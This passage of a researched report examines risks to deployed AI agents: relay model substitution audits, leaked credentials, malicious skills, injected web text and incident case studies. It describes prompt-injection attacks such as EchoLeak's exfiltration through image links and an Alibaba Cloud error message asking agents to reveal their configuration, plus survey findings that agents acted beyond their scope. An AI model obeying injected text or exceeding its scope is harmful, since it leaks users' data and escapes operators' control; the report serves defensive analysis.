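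TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 endpoints that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. After TokenRhythm recalibrated MET and RUT to tolerate the same range of honest set-ups, neither detected anything at 10% substitution.

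The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Qwen model. *API-TAIL* detected it 33% of the time in short answers from one host, but at most 7% of the time in long answers from the developer's own platform, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted. An update or rollback between neighbouring versions is one of the more likely changes an agent will encounter, and it may be nearly undetectable from outside.

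An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But the auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models. The method can also flag hosts that haven't swapped the model. One host openly adds its own system prompt but may well run the right model, and the method flagged it in 79% of simulated audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

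### Shadow APIs in research papers

Zhang and colleagues found the 17 shadow APIs they described in March 2026 by searching research code. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called language-model APIs. Of those projects, 21 used at least one unofficial service. They then searched public code for those services' addresses, which led to more services and a total of 187 papers, 116 of them in peer-reviewed venues. An unnoticed model substitution at these services can therefore affect published findings about the models as well as the work of paying customers.

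The audit covered eight models at each of three of the services, or 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025. The services were chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, meaning that their answers were closest to those of a different model. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Five of the failures were at one service, four at another and two at the third.

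Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints whose models they knew to measure how often the fingerprint test was wrong. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, the test would flag fewer than one of 24 endpoints serving the advertised model, on average. Errors in the method are therefore unlikely to explain all 11 failures, as long as the six test endpoints resemble the real services.

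The individual matches are less convincing than the total number of failures. In four of the 11 failures, the nearest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, which a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. For example, GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o at one service, and GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 at another. At two services, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real swap should have lowered the score far more. The services might have diverted only some requests to another model, or the fingerprint might have identified the wrong model.

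Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, yet it lost more than half its accuracy on medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. If so, an endpoint that answers most of the medical questions incorrectly would still pass an audit that only identifies the model.

An endpoint's price relative to the official price had no detectable relationship with its loss of accuracy, but the sample of 24 endpoints was too small to detect anything other than a strong relationship. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

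### Twenty relays, tested twice

The relay study by Wu and colleagues covers more services and newer models. In October 2026, they bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays. Ten relays charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. Wu and colleagues flagged a relay if its accuracy on their questions differed from the official API's by more than chance would readily explain.

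Seven of the ten cheap relays received a flag for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. The p-value was 0.07, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference. This suggests, but does not establish, that cheap relays are worse. Wu and colleagues also report a stricter count of seven against one, with a p-value of 0.02. They added that analysis after the first missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

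The flags cover very different problems. At one relay, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. Another relay was flagged for a shortfall of less than six percentage points.

Even a large shortfall has several possible causes. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Opus got 6 of 40 questions right when told to refuse explicitly if it did not know an answer, and 20 right without that instruction. A relay that adds its own instructions could therefore make the genuine model look like a much weaker one. One of the two flagged relays outside the cheap group appeared to add a coding program's instructions to requests.

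Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. The test flagged nine combinations in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first and two only in the second. Three of the five flags that disappeared were for small differences that could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

A change at one full-price relay is harder to dismiss. Its version of Astra matched the official one in the first round, so the relay would have passed an audit in early October, but it fell about 25 percentage points behind in the second round. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl had not happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This would make sense if the relay had started sending some of its traffic to an older model.

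Wu and colleagues did not run the same retest on the official API, so the study does not measure how often flags change by themselves. Two rounds are also too few to show how often relays change their routes.

For an agent, the tool-call results may matter more than the quiz scores. Some requests listed a dummy tool and prohibited its use. In the first round, four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to the tool, 24 of them from a single relay. The official API never returned such a call, and the relays returned none in the second round. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the relay, the model or a conversion between formats had produced the calls. They executed none of them, but an agent's program that runs every well-formed call it receives would have executed them all.

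Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests. But *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

### Why the counts differ so much

An industry audit, BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), found far fewer problems. It covered 171 resellers' endpoints over 14 days in April 2026, and ten of them (5.8%) showed at least one sign of substitution. Only two of the 149 endpoints with enough data for a stricter rule showed such signs repeatedly.

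| Audit | Sample | Reason for a flag | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 popular services | Fingerprint closest to another model | 11 of 24 |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 combinations at 20 relays | Accuracy differs from the official API | 14 of 36 |
| Wu and colleagues, both rounds | 35 of the same combinations | The same difference twice | 9 of 35 |
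| BazaarLink, any sign | 171 resellers' endpoints | Several kinds of evidence agree | 10 of 171 |
| BazaarLink, repeated signs | 149 of the same endpoints | Signs recur | 2 of 149 |

Different criteria explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues count any clear difference in accuracy, including one that added instructions might cause. BazaarLink requires separate kinds of evidence to agree that the model itself is different. This rule reduces false alarms but misses more real substitutions. If two independent tests each detected 80% of substitutes, requiring both to agree would catch only 64%.

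The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues picked three services that researchers used heavily. Wu and colleagues recruited cheap relays until they made up half the sample, and excluded services that accept only cryptocurrency. BazaarLink tested many more endpoints but averaged fewer than four checks on each, so it had little chance of catching a relay that switches models occasionally. The three audits also tested different models in different months.

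BazaarLink tested its own method on a small sample. The method detected 17 of 18 substitutions and raised no alarm on six genuine models, but six clean results are statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The company discloses that it sells AI API services, so it has an interest in how trustworthy this market looks. It could benefit from a low count of substitutions as a seller of access, or from a high one as a seller of checks.

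An earlier academic audit of hosts for open-weight models found a rate nearer the high end. Wang and colleagues report that MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. Hidden instructions can also trigger a flag, so some of those 11 may have been running the right weights.

None of these figures estimates the share of all relays that substitute models, or the share of all requests that go to a substituted model. They do give operators who use an unofficial service good reason to check it. They provide almost no evidence about operators who buy directly from a developer, because the studies of closed models used the developer's own endpoint as the reference.

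### The case against software-only checks

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", partly because a substitute can be almost identical to the original model. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the original. When such a copy answered 20% of requests, MET flagged the endpoint no more often than it would have flagged one that served only the original.

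The researchers also found that exact comparison fails for honest endpoints. Across 100 prompts with random sampling switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines, although in theory a model should give the same answer every time. Small numerical differences between processors and software can change a token, and everything after it may then change too. These differences also shift token probabilities.

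Their other objection is that a dishonest provider that recognises an audit can send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Public benchmarks and questions such as "What model are you?" make an audit easy to recognise.

Wang and colleagues later tested a related kind of evasion by training a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones. An auditor can therefore make cheating harder by keeping some questions private, replacing them often, and using prompts that look like normal traffic.

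The newer methods weaken the argument but do not refute it. *API-TAIL* and AgentProv detect many crude substitutions at low cost, whereas MET often could not detect them without also flagging honest hosts. Neither newer method detects everything that Cai and colleagues worry about, and *API-TAIL* avoids the problem of 8-bit copies by counting them as legitimate. A failed audit gives the shop good reason to question its relay, but a pass means only that the test found no difference that day. Cai and colleagues would prefer hardware that can prove which model it runs, but that requires the provider's cooperation.

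### What relays disclose

Relays could answer many of these questions by publishing ordinary documentation. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that third-party gateways largely do not disclose their routing, caching and billing policies. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs, 15 of which belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four of the 17 had closed by the time their paper appeared.

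Relays do report token counts, because they bill for them. For one question in the study by Wu and colleagues, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. The relays may have added a long hidden prompt, or they may count tokens differently. Wu and colleagues could compare the bill with the account balance at one of the three relays, and they found that the customer was paying for the extra tokens. The shop could compare token counts in a few minutes by sending the same request to its relay and to the official API.

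Model names are less informative. One relay returned a dated version name for Astra in 101 of 185 responses and an undated name in the rest, which might reflect two different routes or two ways of writing the same name.

### Fallbacks that developers announce

Developers disclose more about their own fallbacks. OpenAI reroutes some requests in Codex, its coding agent, when its classifiers flag them as possible cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's API can send a flagged request to a fallback model if the operator has enabled this.

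Both are safety measures. The model best at finding flaws in a customer's software may also be the best at finding them for an attacker, and a classifier's only input is the request, which may not reveal the user's purpose. Sending doubtful requests to a less capable model limits the help an attacker gets, while legitimate users still get an answer.

Operators object to having flagged requests sent to another model, because legitimate security work looks much like an attack and they may never have tested the replacement. In February 2026, OpenAI wrongly flagged some Codex users and sent their requests to another model. When an agent reviews code overnight, nobody is watching to notice if its answers get worse.

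A shop that sells household goods sends very few dangerous requests, so nearly every flag on its traffic would be a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and the shop's agent handles 10,000 tickets a month with five requests each, the agent would get about five wrong flags a month. Each could affect more than one request, since Anthropic's system keeps a conversation on the stand-in model for about an hour. The affected tickets would be few, but most would be about chemicals, hacked accounts and similar subjects, where a poor answer may matter more than usual.

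The audits described above would not detect these fallbacks, because their questions are about general knowledge, mathematics or the choice of a calendar and contain nothing a safety classifier should flag. The operator doesn't need an audit if the response names the model that answered. The program can log the name and count every switch without sampling error, provided the developer reports the name correctly and no relay changes it.

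In June 2026, Anthropic briefly planned to limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier models. The limit would not have appeared in this kind of log, because the same model would have kept answering under its own name. To detect it, an outsider would have had to ask about building frontier models, and would have had no unmodified endpoint to compare the answers with, because the official API is the reference.

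## Field measurements of credentials, tools and injected text

Most counts of leaked credentials, weak tool servers and injected text come from companies that sell protection against them. Their products collect the data, so each count covers only the files or customers that one product scans. Many of the figures also cover all kinds of software, of which AI agents are a small part.

### Leaked credentials that still work

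GitGuardian sells software that finds API keys, passwords, tokens and other credentials ("secrets") that people leave in code or messages. It scans new public code on GitHub and checks whether each secret works, where it has a way to do so. In January 2026, it retested a set of secrets that had worked in 2022. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

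These secrets had been public for about four years. GitGuardian automatically emails the author when it detects a secret in public code, so many owners presumably had a warning as well as a good reason to revoke the credential. The result shows how slowly people revoke access even then. It does not measure credential drift directly, because some of these credentials may still be serving their original purpose. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of secrets in the 2022 set, and its retest includes only the kinds of secret it can check automatically. The figure covers all software, not just AI agents.

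Of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025, 77% still worked, compared with 70% for 2024 and 66% for 2023. If owners revoke each year's secrets at the same pace, they revoke 23% within about a year, but only 9%, 6% and 3% of the remainder in the three years after that. A leaked credential that still works after a year will probably still work a year later. The assumption of a constant pace doesn't fully hold, because the 2022 set lost about six percentage points during 2025, while the gap between the 2022 and 2023 sets would predict a loss of only two.

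Some of this delay comes from the fear of breaking whatever depends on a credential, according to GitGuardian's article *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026).

GitGuardian also checks some of its customers' credentials against rules based on OWASP's list for accounts that software uses. Long-lived secrets made up 60% of the problems it flagged, and reused secrets 0.7%. These are shares of the flagged problems, not of all the credentials checked. The figure for reuse may be low partly because reuse is harder to detect. A scanner can often read a key's age from a single record, but it has to compare several systems to find a shared key.

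### Access that nobody uses

A closer measure of credential drift comes from Entro, which sells software for managing non-human identities (NHIs), the accounts and keys that programs use. Its *NHI Threats & Mitigation Part 3* reports that 40% of secrets are idle, meaning valid but unused. An idle credential needs no permissions at present, so all the access it grants is surplus. However, the share depends on how long a credential must go unused before it counts as idle. A key used only for the annual accounts, for example, would look idle for most of the year.

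Okta says that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them, and credits the figure to OWASP's entry on long-lived secrets. Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, another vendor's account of the same entry, lists several statistics but not this one. Okta names no population or method, so the 47 days can't serve as a measurement.

Such an average would also be hard to calculate. Someone would have to record the day each credential's task ended, and an organisation that keeps such records probably revokes credentials faster than most. Many surplus credentials would still be active on the day of the count, so nobody could know how long they would last.

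Astrix's own statistics have clearer origins. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance report for the finding that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking these credentials. It credits the security companies Datadog and Orca Security for the figure that 60% of cloud credentials are more than a year old. Both statistics cover all software, not just AI agents.

### Secrets in agents' files

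An application that uses MCP usually reads its server addresses from a configuration file, which may also contain the credentials for those servers. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked at the time. The true number may be higher because many kinds of secret have no automatic check.

About 14% of the working secrets were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. A stranger could have used them to try to open roughly 300 databases, often with more access than the agent needed. GitGuardian blames some of the leaks on popular MCP servers' set-up guides, which show users how to put the key directly in the file. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* also describes poor credential practices in these files.

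The MCP total is about one in 1,200 of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian counted in public code that year. GitGuardian doesn't count configuration files that contain no secret, so the data don't provide a leak rate, and an operator can't use them to estimate the chance that its own file is public.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) does report the sample size for a similar problem. Claude Code's local settings file stores commands that a developer has approved, and these sometimes include credentials. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells AI security products, scanned about 46,500 published code packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files held live credentials, which is roughly 33 packages, or one in 1,400 of those scanned.

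Coding agents also affect how often secrets leak. In 2025, 3.2% of the commits (saved changes to code) that Claude Code co-authored contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But from April onward, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines, so the rate per line may have been about the same. By December, its rate per commit had fallen to the human baseline. GitGuardian adds that a person still decides what to publish.

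Another GitGuardian dataset gives some idea of how much ambient access an agent could pick up from the machine it runs on. GitGuardian analysed the credentials that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 found on infected machines. The 6,943 machines held 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. A working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would rarely have removed it. The infected machines were not a random sample, and 59% were automated build machines rather than personal computers.

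GitGuardian's page shows that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, valid or not. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026), an article by a GitGuardian employee, overstates this as more than ten *valid* credentials on over 44% of *developer laptops*. The full report gives a different figure, about 30%, but the machine counts that GitGuardian published support 44%.

| Count | Result | What it covers |
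|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, secrets that worked in 2022 | 64% still worked in January 2026 | All software |
| Entro, identified secrets | 40% valid but unused | All software |
| Entro's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, machine identities in the cloud | 7.5% between five and ten years old | All software |
| GitGuardian, MCP-related files | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them working | Agents and other MCP applications |
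| GitGuardian, public workspaces of OpenClaw agents | More than 180 secrets | Agents |
| Check Point Research, published code packages | Settings file in 428 of 46,500 | Coding agents |

### MCP servers and skill marketplaces

Check Point Research found security weaknesses in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it reviewed. The percentage is hard to interpret without a breakdown by severity, since a weakness could be a missing safeguard or a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. A weakness also doesn't mean that a server is malicious. The courier might be honest and still run a server that lets a stranger change the text returned to the shop's agent.

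The most concrete figure for malicious tools comes from a scan that found over 300 malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, which supplies skills for OpenClaw agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this scan and another study that found hundreds more skills that leak credentials through the text the model processes.

A count of malicious skills in a marketplace doesn't show what share of listings they make up or how many agents loaded them. Three hundred would be 10% of a marketplace with 3,000 entries but 1% of one with 30,000. One popular malicious skill could also do more harm than 299 that nobody installed. The *AgentS4D* experiments showed that hostile skills often work once an agent loads them, so the number of installations matters.

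### Flaws in the agent's own program

Zhang, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that audited the shadow APIs) mainly studied the harness, the program around the model. In a local agent such as OpenClaw, every part of the harness runs with the full permissions of the person who started it, so a fault in one part can expose everything that person can access.

Zhang and colleagues started with the 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They recovered the faulty code for 446, of which 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorization bypass, in which the program lets a caller do something it should refuse. Such a flaw can defeat a careful review of credentials, because the reviewer approves a limit that the program doesn't enforce.

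The number of advisories depends on how many people look for flaws as well as on code quality. According to GitGuardian, OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026, so many people were looking for flaws in it. A less popular agent with ten advisories might be safer, or fewer people may have looked.

The team then tested whether code scanners could have found these flaws. They wrote new rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories published before April. The table gives the results for the 217 later advisories.

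| Scanner | Detected with its standard rules | Detected with the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The definition of detection is generous. A scanner got credit if it raised any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the alarm was unrelated to the flaw.

The new rules also produce many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran them on the OpenClaw code of 5 June 2026 and checked 50 of the alarms by hand. Six (12%) were real, so a developer would have to read about eight alarms for each real flaw. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 24%.

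This is the most detailed field evidence on agent software, but it covers a single project. The evidence concerns ordinary programming faults, and the scanners can't detect failures that depend on the model's judgement. The shop's support agent runs on a server with its own service account, so it may have different kinds of flaws.

### How many tools an agent holds

No public data appears to show how many tools a typical deployed agent has or how many it uses. Check Point Research reports that the average organisation uses ten AI applications a month, many of them without formal approval. This figure shows unreviewed adoption but does not measure the number of tools, because one application might be a translation website with no access to anything and another an agent with 50 tools.

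An operator could calculate the missing figure from its own logs. If H is the number of tools an agent holds and U the number it called at least once in a chosen period, then

unused share = 1 − U / H

If the shop's agent has 23 tools and called nine of them in the past 90 days, the unused share is 14/23, or 61%. As with idle credentials, the result depends on the period measured, because the agent may need some tools, such as the one for reporting fraud, only twice a year.

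Model providers are well placed to measure this across many customers because tool lists and the resulting calls pass through their systems. They could publish typical values of U and H without revealing any customer's data. Until someone does, the evidence for tool sprawl consists mainly of examples and counts of what is available to install.

### Injected text on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported a search for injected text in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. A program first picked out pages with phrases typical of injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were needed because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

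Many of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to influence AI summaries. Some site owners wanted an assistant to recommend their business, and others wanted AI agents to stay away. Google found a small number meant to steal data and several meant to delete a user's files. These were mostly crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner.

Google's search of archived web pages found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search probably missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media. Google also makes the kind of agent these pages target, so it has an interest both in finding such text and in reassuring users about it.

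Check Point Research cites a study of 1.2 billion web addresses that found roughly 15,300 injections, about one per 78,000. Around 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors never see. Check Point also cites research by another security company, Forcepoint, that confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, destruction of data or theft of API keys.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares work by Google and Forcepoint. Neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

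Legitimate businesses write some injected text. Check Point reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking such a link could save an instruction to trust the company in the assistant's memory. That instruction could influence recommendations long after the user has forgotten the link.

All of these scans count text that somebody published. They don't show whether an agent read it, let alone obeyed.

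### Injected text in live traffic

Check Point's products screen the prompts that customers send to AI systems, so they can detect injected text that has reached an application. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, according to Check Point Research. The rate for short malicious prompts stayed about the same. Long prompts more often contain web pages, documents or tool results, so Check Point interprets the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

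The 1% figure may be a share of long prompts only, because Check Point's chart shows a median detection rate for each prompt length. If so, the share of all prompts would be smaller.

A detection is also only an alarm. If q is the share of prompts that contain an attack, d the share of attacks that the filter detects and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake, the detection rate is

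q × d + (1 − q) × f

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1% of prompts contain an attack (q), and that a filter flags 90% of those (d) and 0.5% of harmless prompts (f). Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter flags 90 of the 100 that contain an attack and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The detection rate, meaning the share of all prompts flagged, is 0.59%, but only 15% of the flagged prompts contain an attack.

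The rate can therefore rise without any new attacks. Check Point notes that prompts now include more outside content as more organisations adopt agents. A long article about prompt injection could set off the filter, just as such articles complicated Google's search, and a filter update could suddenly change d or f. A fivefold rise in two months might still reflect mostly real attacks, particularly since short prompts showed no such change, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

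They also don't show how many attacks succeeded, because the filter may have blocked the text or the model may have ignored it. Counting successes would require records of what each agent did next, and even a successful injection can leave a log that looks normal.

These measurements can be used to estimate the expected number of successful attacks as N × q × s, where N is the number of items an agent reads, q is the fraction that contain an injection, and s is the chance that each injection succeeds. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a month and s is 2%. At the web study's rate of one injection per 78,000 addresses, the agent would encounter an injection about once every eight months, and one would succeed about once every 33 years. At Check Point's rate of 1%, it would encounter 100 a month, and two would succeed.

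The two estimates of q differ by a factor of nearly 800, and neither applies well to the shop. Most of the web injections in the first estimate probably aim at something harmless, and agents don't read pages at random. The second may include many false alarms and attacks that users typed themselves. The shop's tickets come from people who know that a support system will read them, and there seems to be no published count of injections in support tickets.

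### Surveys of agents that exceed their scope

Surveys cover events that no scanner records. SailPoint, which sells identity software, reported that 80% of organisations had agents that acted beyond their intended scope. The figure counts organisations rather than incidents, so an organisation with one incident in a year counts the same as one with an incident every hour.

The incident rate per agent implied by the survey therefore depends heavily on how many agents each organisation has. If each agent has an independent chance p of at least one such incident, the share of organisations with n agents that have something to report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as for repeated attack attempts. The survey's 80% is compatible with a p of about 3% if each organisation has 50 agents, or about 28% if each has five.

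Respondents also have to decide what counts as an incident. At the shop, one manager might count the agent looking up an address in the returns export, while another might count only a leak. Someone who never wrote down the agent's scope has nothing to compare its actions with. An organisation with good logs may report more incidents than one that keeps none, so a high score can partly reflect better monitoring. Field counts such as GitGuardian's retest avoid this problem because testing a credential shows whether it works.

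Reported causes of breaches need the same caution. Respondents in Sophos' *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026) cited weak management of non-human identities as a cause in 41% of identity breaches, just behind human error at 43%. The 41% figure covers all software, not just AI agents, and the two causes overlap. If an employee forgets to revoke an agent's token, one respondent may call it human error and another weak management.

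## Incidents in deployed systems

A case report can give details that a survey answer leaves out, such as which account an attacker held, what that account gave access to and who noticed. For the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, someone directly involved published a vulnerability entry, a company notice, a victim's statement or a post-mortem. Most of these records come from companies that need to reassure customers, so they tend to describe what the company fixed in more detail than how much went wrong.

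### Injected text in business assistants

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, who found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the CVE catalogue of software flaws.

The attack started with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot's search retrieved the email and placed its text in the model's input alongside internal documents. The injected text got the model to put private information into the web address of a picture in its answer. The user's software loaded the picture automatically, and that request sent the information outside the company. Microsoft had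 a filter for injected text and restrictions on outside links and pictures, but the researchers bypassed each of them.

Copilot reads with the user's permissions, so the attacker could have reached anything the user could open. In an older company, that may include folders somebody shared with all staff years ago.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also said the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration on a live product and doesn't belong in a count of breaches. Outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's statement because Microsoft holds most of the records that would show an earlier attack.

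Copilot did not need a tool for sending messages, because displaying an answer was enough to leak data. The count of dangerous tool combinations, r × u × s, is zero for an assistant with no outgoing tools, yet data could still have leaked. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar way to leak data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agents for working with customer records. A set of weaknesses called "SalesBleed" meant that injected text could expose those records through DNS lookups, the routine queries that turn a website's name into a network address. Few people reviewing an agent's tools would list a DNS lookup as a way to send data.

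### A supplier that injected its customers' agents

In December 2026, a developer found injected text in error messages from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider. His agent had been running queries through the company's official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), calls to several services started failing after about an hour of normal use, and some of the errors included a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent.

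The text included a request for the computer's login name and public network address, the agent's name and model, its task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it was allowed to use. That is much of the agent's configuration, and none of it was necessary for a cloud query.

When the developer repeated the requests from a separate program, the replies came with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. This suggested that the text came from the service itself and not from a tampered copy of the tool. On 2 December, the company confirmed that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

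The developer's agent sent none of the information, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The company blamed a high rate of calls, but that does not explain why the developer could trigger the text with a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

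The certificate correctly showed where the message came from, but the message was still an instruction that neither the user nor the agent's operator had given. If the shop exempted established suppliers from its injection filter, messages like this would get through.

### Standing tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that Salesloft sells for business websites. (Its name is unrelated to credential drift.) It talks to visitors and passes promising ones to the sales team. To do this, it held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services.

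Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated for Salesloft, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, which they used between 8 and 18 August to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

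The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support cases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account. It saw no misuse of the tokens but replaced them all.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August. This ended the attacker's access immediately, but the attacker had already been using the tokens for at least ten days. Salesloft later took Drift offline.

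Okta, also a Drift customer, reported that someone tried to access its Salesforce account with a valid stolen token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

The attacker didn't have to mislead the chat agent, so the breach is evidence about standing tokens and provides almost no evidence about how agents behave. It also involved credential drift for any customer that had stopped using Drift but left the token active, since that company would have been exposed for no benefit. Customers still using Drift had presumably approved the access.

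### One provider's breach and three of its customers

Fourteen months later, a similar theft began at Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own infrastructure to answer other companies' requests. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two break-ins. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, a financially motivated criminal group took account and billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. On 24 October, an intruder used a hacked cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and more customer data. Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and notified the affected customers.

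*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that three of those customers have traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in, and the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there. Uber's alerts never went off. Alerts usually respond to unusual activity, and a supplier logging in with its own credential can look normal.

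According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion, which makes a workspace application, first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, 27 days after the first discovery and nine days after the second break-in. The stolen data at first appeared to be synthetic test data, but Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data, and on 9 November Notion contacted the affected customers, fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

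The exposed data included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, and most had no label showing who had written them. The transcripts could still contain passwords, so Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat.

The breach spread furthest at Cursor, the coding-agent company. *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor's November post-mortem, begins with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave read-only access to a storage area containing agent traces, the records of what coding agents read and did, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. A few traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's business software. The attacker found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials there, including some that users had sent to the support team.

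The original key could not change anything, so a reviewer would have found little to object to. But it effectively gave access to every system that a credential in the traces could open, and to any further systems that credentials stored in those systems could open. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so some of the credentials that worked in October 2026 were probably at least nine months old.

Agent traces can contain credentials that nobody pasted in. When an agent opens a settings file, the trace records any keys in it, and those copies remain after the task ends if the operator keeps the trace.

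Cursor says its own monitoring systems identified the unauthorised activity, but does not say when. It deactivated the key, replaced every credential in use across its internal systems and added scanning for secrets. Where possible, it also limited the locations from which its credentials work. The same kind of control had protected Okta a year earlier.

As a further precaution, Cursor moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks, and Notion stopped serving open-weight models through it. Both responses were sensible, but they also changed the endpoint, so a security measure can suddenly alter an agent's behaviour.

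### Tools that turned malicious after adoption

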